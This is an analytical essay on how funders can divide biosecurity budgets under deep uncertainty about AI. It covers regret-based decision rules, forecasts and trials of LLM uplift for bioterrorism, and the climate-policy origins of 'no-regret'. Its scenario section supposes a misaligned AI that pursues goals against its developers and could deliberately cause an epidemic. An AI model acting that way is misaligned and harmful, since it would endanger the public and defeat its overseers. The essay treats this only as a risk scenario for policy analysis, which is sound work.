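# No-regret and minimax-regret reasoning in biosecurity investment under AI uncertainty

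## The investment decision and its unknown odds

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and containing dangerous disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Governments pay for most of it, and some foundations also contribute. Their budgets are fixed, and much of what they buy takes years to become useful, because laboratories have to hire and train people and vaccine makers have to build production lines. Funders therefore have to spend the money long before they know which threat will appear, or whether one will. Artificial intelligence makes choosing what to fund harder, because it may increase the number of people able to cause an outbreak, and specialists disagree about how much.

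Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that when society faces several dangers (their list includes bioterrorism and "mega-viruses"), it can't decide which to avert by separately comparing the cost of averting each one with the harm it would do. Even if averting each danger is worth its cost, society should not necessarily avert them all. The conflict is easy to see under a fixed budget, where a dollar spent on vaccines can't be spent on laboratories.

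### Four scenarios

A scenario is one way the world might turn out, which analysts hold fixed to compare options within it. Four scenarios matter for this decision. Three involve a deliberate attack and differ in its source, meaning who or what causes the outbreak. The fourth has no attack.

Human misuse means an attack by an individual or a small group. Such people usually have little money, no proper laboratory and patchy skills. Their aims range from political terror to revenge to bringing on the end of the world. Some do not expect to survive, so the threat of punishment does little to stop them. Their lack of skill has largely protected everyone else. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed in its attempts at biological weapons despite having funds and trained scientists. The worry about AI in this scenario is uplift, the amount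 by which access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

A state programme has trained staff, a budget, secure buildings and years to work in, all of which the lone attacker lacks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme anyway. A government's aims are normally military or political, and it has its own population to protect, so it has reason to avoid a disease that nobody can control. That reason is weaker if the government believes it can protect its own people first, and even a government that wants to avoid such a disease could have an accident inside its programme.

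A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, against their interests. It might know more biology than any single specialist. Its resources are harder to guess, because it would need people or automated equipment to do physical work. Its aims are the hardest to guess. It could not catch the disease, so fear of infection would not restrain it as it does a government. There is no recorded outbreak caused by such a system to learn from.

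These three differ in whose goal the outbreak serves, but they can overlap, since a terrorist or a weapons laboratory may well use AI as a tool.

In the baseline scenario there is no deliberate attack, but natural outbreaks still occur and can do enormous harm. Shearer, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*, put the deaths from the 1918 influenza in the tens of millions, and note that the milder strain of 2009 reached 74 countries within four months. Many governments had prepared for a far more lethal bird flu and had to scale down their response to the 2009 outbreak in a hurry. Planners still have to guess which pathogen will come, even though this scenario has the longest historical record.

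### Three things to buy

Synthesis screening acts before an outbreak. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order check each order and customer before making the material, to keep dangerous sequences away from people with no good reason to have them. In the baseline scenario the virus arises naturally, so screening would not prevent the outbreak.

Pathogen surveillance is used early in an outbreak, when few people know that a disease is spreading. Health agencies test patients, travellers or sewage, in some places with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can find unexpected pathogens. Surveillance can also guide the response after a disease is detected. Shearer and colleagues describe British and Australian plans to study the first few hundred cases and their households closely, so that officials learn how easily the disease spreads and how severe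 it is while they can still change course.

During an outbreak, a government can hand out stockpiled countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment) at once instead of waiting its turn for new production. How much they help depends heavily on whether they suit the pathogen.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most later discussion rests on the American economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In everyday speech, "risk" covers any unpleasant possibility. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, limited the word to cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. Knight thought the two were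 so different that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

The four scenarios differ in how well past records can be used to estimate their odds, as an insurer would. Natural pandemics occur a few times a century, which is often enough to estimate a rough frequency. There are some records of attacks by groups and of state programmes, but secrecy hides part of the evidence, and AI may have changed the conditions that produced it. There are no past cases for misaligned AI.

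*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Biosecurity involves all three problems. People dispute the chance of an attack. They also dispute the right model, for example whether amateurs are held back by missing knowledge or missing laboratory skill, and an expert who is wrong about that will misjudge uplift even if the calculations are careful. Two funders who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much more a small chance of human extinction should count than a near-certainty of another bad influenza outbreak.

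*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop whose participants preferred specific, measurable warning signs, each tied to a response, so that action need not wait until the risk is fully quantified. This is a sensible way to decide when to react, but it is less help in dividing a budget today, because a stockpile that a government orders only after a warning sign appears may come too late.

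### Reading a payoff table

A payoff table sets out a decision of this kind. Each row is an option, each column is a scenario, and each cell holds a number, where higher is better, for how good the result is if the chooser takes that option and that scenario comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk.

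| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The walker chooses the row, but the column depends on the weather. In the top row, taking the umbrella gives a middling result in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has something awkward to carry. Leaving it at home gives the best result if the day is dry and the worst if it rains. Each column compares the two options in the same weather. Regret uses this comparison to measure the gap between an option's result and the best available in that scenario.

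A walker who knows the odds can calculate each option's expected value by multiplying each payoff in its row by the probability of that column and adding the results. With a 60 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 plus 0.4 × 10, which is 4, so taking it is the better choice.

But the answer depends on the payoffs as much as on the forecast. In the encyclopedia's second version of the example, carrying the umbrella is worth 4 in either weather, getting wet is worth 2, and walking free and dry is worth 8. The order of preference and the forecast are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. A planner therefore needs to know how much worse a pandemic is than a wasted stockpile, not just that it is worse.

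For biosecurity, the same table has the three measures as rows, perhaps with mixtures of them, and the four scenarios as columns. This format assumes that the planner decides once and that the decision does not alter the scenarios. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022), which studies decisions about things like power stations, states this assumption openly. In biosecurity the decision could alter the scenarios, because an attacker who can see the defences may well change his plans.

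### What one expected value hides

Suppose a programme costs $200 million a year and would halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. One group of experts puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The programme's expected benefit is $500 million a year on the first estimate and $50 million on the second, so only the first justifies the cost.

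An analyst who wants a single figure might take the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, which gives a benefit of $275 million and a recommendation to buy. Another might take the geometric mean, a reasonable choice when estimates differ by multiples, which gives about $158 million and a recommendation not to buy. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends on the averaging method, which a minister is unlikely ever to hear about.

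Another odd property of the simple average is that it depends very little on the sceptical group's estimate. The higher estimate contributes more than nine tenths of the $275 million, so if the sceptical group cut its figure a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, the average benefit would fall only to about $250 million.

If the programme cost $20 million, both groups would buy it despite their tenfold disagreement about the odds. At $200 million, it pays for itself only if the annual chance is above 1 in 2,500. That threshold falls between the two estimates, so the groups would disagree about whether to buy it. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking of any analysis that uses probabilities how different they would need to be to change the conclusion, which a single expected value does not show.

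They also make a more political complaint, that where the evidence allows a wide range of probabilities, each party to a dispute can be expected to choose the ones that favour the policy it already wanted. They grant that weighting outcomes by likelihood works well for many short-term problems, and that it is the only logically consistent way to decide where its assumptions hold. They object to using it where the likelihoods have no solid basis.

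### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a one-off event as easily as about dice. They reply that people who decline to state a probability still imply a range of probabilities through their choices. A funder who buys the $200 million programme acts as if the chance of attack were above 1 in 2,500, and one who refuses acts as if it were below that. Likewise, the walker who takes the umbrella, on the first set of payoffs, acts as if rain were more likely than not. Bayesians argue that it is better to state the implied range so that other people can inspect it.

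In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency must choose as if they held probabilities and maximised expected value, with "value" measured by their own preferences. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule that implies no probabilities will break a plausible axiom. This includes minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret over all scenarios is smallest. They also point out that proofs of this kind need further assumptions, some of which fit infrastructure planning poorly. Savage's original version, for example, requires infinitely many scenarios.

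Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, makes the point without axioms. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish whatever you think about the weather. A person with one definite probability of rain never refuses both, because A is attractive below 60 per cent and B above 40. A person who says only "somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent" might find each bet optional when it comes, and refuse both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities, even on thin evidence.

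That conclusion seems too strong. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions demand too much and that someone with a range of probabilities can still make a sensible sequence of decisions. A funder can also accept the lesson about consistency and evaluate its purchases together without assigning a precise probability to an AI-caused pandemic.

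Knight's position is more awkward than his reputation suggests. *'We simply do not know'*, a paper on uncertainty in regulation, presents him as denying that subjective probabilities could remove the problem. It borrows an example from Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but who would act on it? Yet Knight also wrote that the difference between risk and uncertainty doesn't affect conduct when only a single case is at issue, because people express their guess as a probability and regard it as they would any other. This describes how people behave and does not show that their guesses are good.

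The same goes for the Bayesian reply, which works backwards from a decision to the beliefs that would justify it, given the payoffs, but supplies no evidence for those beliefs. It is still a good check if used modestly. Sunstein (2024) considers break-even analysis valuable, which calculates how likely a harm must be for a measure to be worth its cost, though he accepts that in rare cases agencies know too little even to do this.

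The American judge Richard Posner ran the check on actual spending. According to the American magazine Reason, he imagined a plague that kills 100 million Americans, counted $7 million for each life and added $300 trillion for suffering, for a total cost of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Dividing that spending by the total cost gave an implied annual chance of 1 in 500,000. This assumes the $2 billion would remove the danger entirely. If it removed only a tenth, the implied chance would be 1 in 50,000. Posner held that the real chance was much higher than 1 in 500,000 but did not say how much higher.

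## How uncertain the likelihoods of attack are

Real forecasters disagree far more than the two groups of experts in the invented example, whose estimates of the annual chance of an attack differed tenfold. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the answers were 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) or lower and another quarter were 1 per cent or higher, so even the middle half of the group spans a factor of 200.

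Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in the evidence that researchers could still fill, such as how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. The disagreement is also about other people's intentions, which are much harder to study.

### The record of past attacks

Very few cases of human misuse are on record, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a review that counted nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019.

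Fifty years without such an attack rules out little. If the annual chance were a constant p, the probability of 50 years in a row without an attack would be (1 − p)^50. That is about 60 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and it drops to 5 per cent, a common cut-off for rejecting a hypothesis, only when p reaches 5.8 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against an annual chance much above 6 per cent, but it can hardly distinguish 1 per cent from 0.001 per cent, and most of the dispute lies between those two. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, which people worried about AI deny.

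The record suggests that biological attacks are rare partly because few people with the skill to carry one out want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about people who have the motive and lack only the ability. He suspects that there are many of them, though nobody has counted.

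### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, is the largest attempt to quantify this risk. LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI systems had reached particular levels of ability by early 2026, and if governments and companies had taken particular precautions.

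The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent assuming that an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and some of the other abilities on the list had a similar effect. The estimate was 1.25 per cent assuming that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also had working safeguards against misuse and the law required synthesis screening. The 0.4 per cent is for both precautions together, so we can't tell from it how much each would contribute.

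The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent doesn't isolate the harm done by one ability, because a forecaster who imagines AI matching the best virologists by early 2026 is also imagining fast AI progress in general, and may raise the estimate for that reason too. The study's charts show confidence intervals for each median, but these measure how precisely the institute located the middle of the group, not how far apart its members were. The 200-fold spread comes from the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which happened to have the same median.

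AI had passed one of the thresholds by the time the institute published. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave the virology test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that o3 matched the top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably reached a second ability on the list.

The median expert's estimate may not have risen to 1.5 per cent, because the experts gave that figure for a world they thought was years away. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress, that figure still applies. But if they overestimated how capable an AI must be to pass such a test, a pass is weaker evidence of danger than they supposed.

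### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomised trial gives some support to the second explanation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received training in the work, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

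Only four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. There were signs of a smaller benefit elsewhere. The LLM group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. It also generally got further through the steps before giving up or running out of time. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to LLMs multiplied the success rate at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, which covers everything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

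The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but it does little to rule out a smaller effect.

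The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants were given their equipment and materials and practised separate tasks without having to join them into a single project. It may also have understated what AI can do, because they had only four hours of training with LLMs, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team stresses that the experiment covers a single threat, beginners doing laboratory work, and leaves out questions such as how much AI helps a team of experts. The team member wants similar trials about every six months, because four new leading models came out during this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little compared with the budgets that depend on the results.

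AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. When Scale AI ran a similar comparison entirely on computers, non-experts with LLMs beat the internet-only group on nearly all tasks and sometimes beat specialists. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that AI helped less in their trial because beginners often can't tell when a model's advice is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups in their trial named YouTube as their most useful resource.

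### How much the trial changed minds

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial before the results came out. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group to finish the core tasks, so the forecasters overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much the LLM would help. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30 and 40 per cent. The superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent. The groups of forecasters were small, so the gaps between them are uncertain, but Parry and colleagues judged the ranking robust because it held in more than three quarters of the random resamples they drew from the answers.

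Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That is a small change given how surprising the results were, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. The forecasters' other answers fit that view. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in skill would therefore roughly double the risk from the original 0.3 per cent.

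Their estimates were also much closer together the second time. This does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty had shrunk, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, and people who learn that they are outliers tend to move towards the middle even without new evidence.

### Building the estimate from its parts

Righetti, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, takes a different approach and breaks an attack into stages. His model covers only individuals and very small groups, and only viruses that go on to kill more than 10,000 people. It divides people into wet-lab biologists with doctorates (those who do hands-on laboratory work), graduates in science and technology, and everyone else. For each type it multiplies four quantities:

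number of people × share able to make a virus × share able to carry out the rest of the plan × share who would try in a given year

Adding up the three types gives the expected number of attacks a year, and multiplying that number by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic gives the annual risk. Multiplying that risk by a sixth quantity, the number of deaths per epidemic, gives the expected number of deaths a year.

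On Righetti's central estimates, about 89,000 people could carry out an attack today, but so few would want to that the chance of an attack is around 1 per cent a year, and only about a fifth of attacks would cause an epidemic. After running the model many times with different inputs, he puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan competently. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, while the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75). The risk grows more slowly because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and he assumes non-specialists are less inclined to try. These figures assume no new safeguards.

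The estimate is most sensitive to how ability and willingness combine. In the baseline, the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. If only the share of science graduates who can make a virus rose, to 10 per cent, the toll would stay below 10,000. If only their willingness rose, to one person in a million, it would stay below 33,000. If both rose, it would exceed 100,000. The toll therefore depends heavily on whether people become more interested in biological attacks as these become easier. Righetti assumes that AI would double science graduates' willingness to try, but nobody has direct evidence for this. Defences might reduce willingness by putting attackers off.

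Hong and colleagues' result makes it less likely that models had reached Righetti's threshold by mid-2025, although he specifies a longer trial of one complete procedure, which they did not run. The result doesn't quite rule out that they had, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the core tasks allows the LLM group's true success rate to be 2.62 times the other group's. From a starting point of 6.6 per cent, that would be a gain of nearly 11 percentage points.

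Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their medians were slightly lower than Righetti's, at 0.1 per cent a year without the AI advance and 0.6 per cent with it. But for some inputs, one reviewer's whole range was below another's. Their estimates of the chance that a credible design for an epidemic virus exists at all formed a high cluster and a low one, so an average would represent almost nobody's view. Uncertainty also grows as the model multiplies its stages together. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

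The central figures from GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute are close together, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The figures cover different events, since the institute counts epidemics with any human cause but only those that kill more than 100,000 people. The field is also small, and its members' estimates are not independent. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, and the superforecasters among them came from the institute's study. Righetti worked on both that study and the laboratory trial.

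AI companies publish assessments of their own models too. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping beginners to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 with stricter protections than it required for its weaker models, but said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. It also said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, partly because governments restrict the information. Both companies have since released newer models. Their ratings help them decide which safeguards to switch on, but a planner still can't convert "on the cusp" into an annual probability.

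### State programmes

There is better evidence that states have biological weapons programmes, but hardly any about how likely a government is to use such weapons. The US State Department has assessed in successive annual reports on arms-control compliance, including the 2024 edition, that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and it has raised concerns about activities in China and Iran. Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show whether any of those governments would release a weapon, or whether it would choose one that spreads from person to person.

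Intelligence agencies have also both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programmes. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, yet Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had an active biological weapons programme, but investigators later found none.

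The likelihood of a biological attack is hard to estimate partly because much of the equipment and expertise also has peaceful uses, such as making vaccines, so a satellite photograph of a laboratory proves little. A deeper problem, which better spying would not solve, is that a government may not yet have decided whether to attack. It can keep a programme for decades as a deterrent or out of bureaucratic habit, and decide to use it only in a war that nobody has foreseen.

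The Soviet programme had at least one lethal accident and caused no known epidemic on purpose, but a single case is weak evidence that accidents are a larger danger than attacks. The institute's forecasts don't help either, because "human-caused" covers states, individuals and, in the follow-up survey at least, accidents, and no one has published a way to separate the state share.

### Misaligned AI

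Anthropic rates misalignment risk as "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which describes the company's tests of the model. The rating is a developer's judgement of its own product, with no number attached. It also covers only one model, whereas a funder must consider every system that any company or government might build over the life of a stockpile or laboratory.

The calculation that gave a weak limit for terrorism gives almost no limit here, because there are no past cases to count. Even if AI systems capable of causing an outbreak had existed for three years and none had done so, an annual chance as high as 63 per cent would still leave a 5 per cent probability of three years without an outbreak. Everyone believes the chance is far lower than that, but because of arguments about how AI systems behave and what they can physically do, and three years without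 an outbreak would add almost nothing to those arguments. Good behaviour by today's systems is also limited evidence about more capable ones. People can state a degree of belief, as Bayesians recommend, but two careful people could give figures that differ by a factor of thousands, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

### Natural epidemics

The historical record is most useful for the baseline scenario. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani and colleagues (2021) used data on epidemics since 1600 to estimate that the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is about 2 per cent in any year. For one on the scale of the 1918 influenza, their estimates range from 0.3 to 1.9 per cent a year, depending on the period of history. They also warn that the annual chance of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as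 diseases cross more often from animals to people.

Severity is harder to estimate than frequency, because a few enormous epidemics account for much of the average. In Righetti's comparison of estimates, the data of Marani and colleagues imply an average of 2.2 million deaths for each year that an epidemic lasts. Glennerster and colleagues (2023), who used only modern data and left out the most extreme possibilities, arrived at 1.5 million. Most of the averages in the comparison fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if Righetti excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Even with four centuries of data, a planner still has to decide how seriously to take events that have almost never happened.

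The likelihood of attack may also change during the life of whatever a funder buys. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives annual risks from forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity. Both superforecasters and specialists expected a higher annual risk from genetically engineered pathogens in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030. The paper treats this as weak evidence because most of the changes were much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters.

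The table below gives annual figures for each scenario. The rows cover events of different sizes and some overlap, so adding them would be meaningless. The hypothetical $200 million programme was worth buying if a $1 trillion attack had an annual chance above 0.04 per cent. That threshold falls inside the range for human misuse even before any AI advance.

| Scenario | Event | Low | High | Source |
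|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse, before the AI advance | Epidemic above 10,000 deaths, caused by an individual or very small group | 0.02% | 1.4% | Righetti, 90% range |
| Human misuse, after the AI advance and without new safeguards | Same | 0.15% | 12.75% | Righetti, 90% range |
| Human misuse and state programmes together, including accidents | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage in 2028 | 0.005% | 1% | Parry and colleagues, middle half of forecasters before the trial results |
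| State programme alone | Deliberate epidemic | No usable estimate | No usable estimate | None |
| Misaligned AI | Deliberate epidemic | No usable estimate | No usable estimate | None |
| Baseline | Natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | About 2% | About 6% | Marani and colleagues; the high figure applies their threefold rise |
| Baseline | Natural pandemic on the scale of 1918 | 0.3% | 1.9% | Marani and colleagues, across historical periods |

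## What makes a measure no-regret

Nobody has a usable estimate of how likely a state or a misaligned AI is to cause an epidemic, so a funder would ideally buy something worth having whatever the odds. People often call such a purchase "no-regret", but they use the term for at least four different claims, some much harder to establish than others.

### Four claims under one name

| Claim | What has to be true |
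|---|---|
| Strictly no-regret | In every scenario, no other use of the money does better |
| Loosely no-regret | In every scenario, the benefits exceed the cost |
| Worthwhile without an attack | In the baseline scenario, the benefits exceed the cost |
| Low-regret | The measure may turn out not to have been worth buying, but the loss would be small |

In Anderson and Zachary's formula, the best option in a scenario has zero regret in that scenario. A strictly no-regret measure must therefore be the best option, or tie for best, in every scenario in the payoff table, so its maximum regret is zero.

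A measure can easily be no-regret in the loose sense but not in the strict one. Suppose a government has $1 billion and can build either a network of public health laboratories or a vaccine plant, but not both. The invented figures below are net benefits in billions of dollars.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network | 1 | 20 |
| Vaccine plant | 3 | 15 |

Both projects repay their cost whether or not an attack comes, so both are loosely no-regret. Neither is strictly no-regret, because the better choice depends on whether an attack comes. The government would be $2 billion better off with the plant if there is no attack, and $5 billion better off with the laboratories if there is one.

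If the plant were worth $25 billion in an attack, the laboratories would still repay their cost in both scenarios, but they would be the wrong choice in both. A minister could truthfully say that the laboratories were worth the money in either scenario, even though choosing them was a mistake.

If the government can leave the money unspent, a strictly no-regret measure has to do at least as well as spending nothing in every scenario, so it is also loosely no-regret (or just breaks even). A loosely no-regret measure has to be worthwhile without an attack, because the baseline is one of the scenarios. Measures that work only against deliberate attacks cost money and prevent nothing in the baseline scenario, so they can't be strictly or loosely no-regret, however well they work against attacks.

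A measure that is worthwhile without an attack may not be worthwhile if one occurs. Research on dangerous animal viruses might justify its cost by improving vaccines against natural outbreaks, yet do net harm if an attacker uses the published results. But if a measure is worthwhile without an attack and has no such side effect, it is probably also loosely no-regret, because natural outbreaks still happen in the attack scenarios.

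A low-regret measure loses little money if it turns out to be a mistake. If a $20 million programme achieves nothing, the government loses $20 million, which it can bear, though fifty such programmes would cost $1 billion. The name is slightly misleading, because a programme that loses little compared with buying nothing can still cause large regret if the money would have done much more elsewhere. For example, if the same $20 million would have kept open the only factory able to make a vaccine that people later needed, the regret could run to billions.

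### The term in climate policy

The phrase became established in climate policy, where governments had to decide whether to spend money on cutting emissions before they knew how much damage warming would do. The glossary of the 2001 *Working Group III* report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a no-regrets policy in the loose sense, as one with "net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". The entry then applies a narrower test to cuts in greenhouse gases, which count as no-regret if side benefits such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air cover their cost, without counting the benefits of avoided climate change. IPCC (2007) kept both sentences with small changes of wording. In biosecurity, the equivalent of the narrower test is whether a measure would be worthwhile without an attack.

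Planners then applied the term to adaptation, meaning preparation for whatever climate results. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) notes that new infrastructure will have to cope with a wide range of climates, and that engineers cannot rely on any single climate model to decide which one to design for. It examines five responses. The first is to choose no-regret strategies, which "yield benefits even in absence of climate change". The others are to prefer reversible options, buy safety margins, adapt through institutions and long-term planning as well as construction, and shorten the period each decision covers.

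This definition drops the word "net", so a strategy can qualify by yielding some benefit even if it doesn't repay its cost. A warehouse of masks would do so if hospitals used a few boxes in a bad influenza winter. Slides by Hallegatte (2010) also require benefits in only "most" climate scenarios rather than all, and give better building standards as an example. Fulcrum's commentary *Rethinking flood protection through a no regret lens* is similarly loose. It describes a no-regret flood defence as one that still provides value if the worst forecasts prove wrong, but doesn't specify how much value.

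The meaning of "low-regret" also varies. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, uses it for actions that are fairly cheap and bring fairly large benefits in predicted future climates. It reserves "no-regret" for actions that are cost-effective both now and across a range of future climates, and that involve no hard trade-offs with other policy aims. Yet the IPCC's *Glossary* (2014) defines a "low regrets policy" as one with net benefits in the current climate and in a range of future ones, which is close to the Scottish brief's definition of "no-regret". Ministers who see either label in a proposal therefore need to check which definition it uses.

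In online machine learning, "no-regret" has an unrelated technical meaning. It describes an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over repeated decisions.

### Opportunity cost

The Scottish brief's condition about trade-offs relates to the main objection to no-regret claims, which is that almost every measure has an opportunity cost. That cost is the value of the best thing the same money could have bought instead.

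Climate economists argued for years about whether emissions could be cut at no net cost. The IPCC's 2001 report explains the dispute with a curve called the production frontier, which shows the largest cut in emissions that an economy can make at each level of output. An economy on the curve can cut emissions further only by giving up some output, while an economy below it is wasting resources and could have both lower emissions and higher output. Studies reached different results largely because they started from different assumptions about where the economy was. Those that examined technologies one by one mostly assumed that it was below the curve, and some found cuts that more than paid for themselves. Those that modelled the whole economy assumed that it was on the curve, and so found that every cut had a cost.

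There are good reasons to think economies are below the curve. IPCC (2007) lists poor information, distorted prices, failing institutions, and side benefits that markets do not reward. The last clearly applies to biosecurity, since a company that prevents a pandemic can't charge everyone who stayed healthy. Society may therefore spend too little on prevention, and some measures may be well worth their cost even though nobody has bought them. This argument supports spending more on biosecurity as a whole, but it doesn't show which measure a funder should choose. If several neglected measures would each repay their cost and the budget covers only one, funding that one still has an opportunity cost, because the others go unfunded.

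The 2001 report mentions a broader definition, which adds the requirement that a no-regrets policy not rule out even better outcomes, for example by locking society into an inferior technology. This is closer to the strict sense, but the report says the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted it. The usual definition therefore left out the comparison with alternatives, which matters most under a fixed budget.

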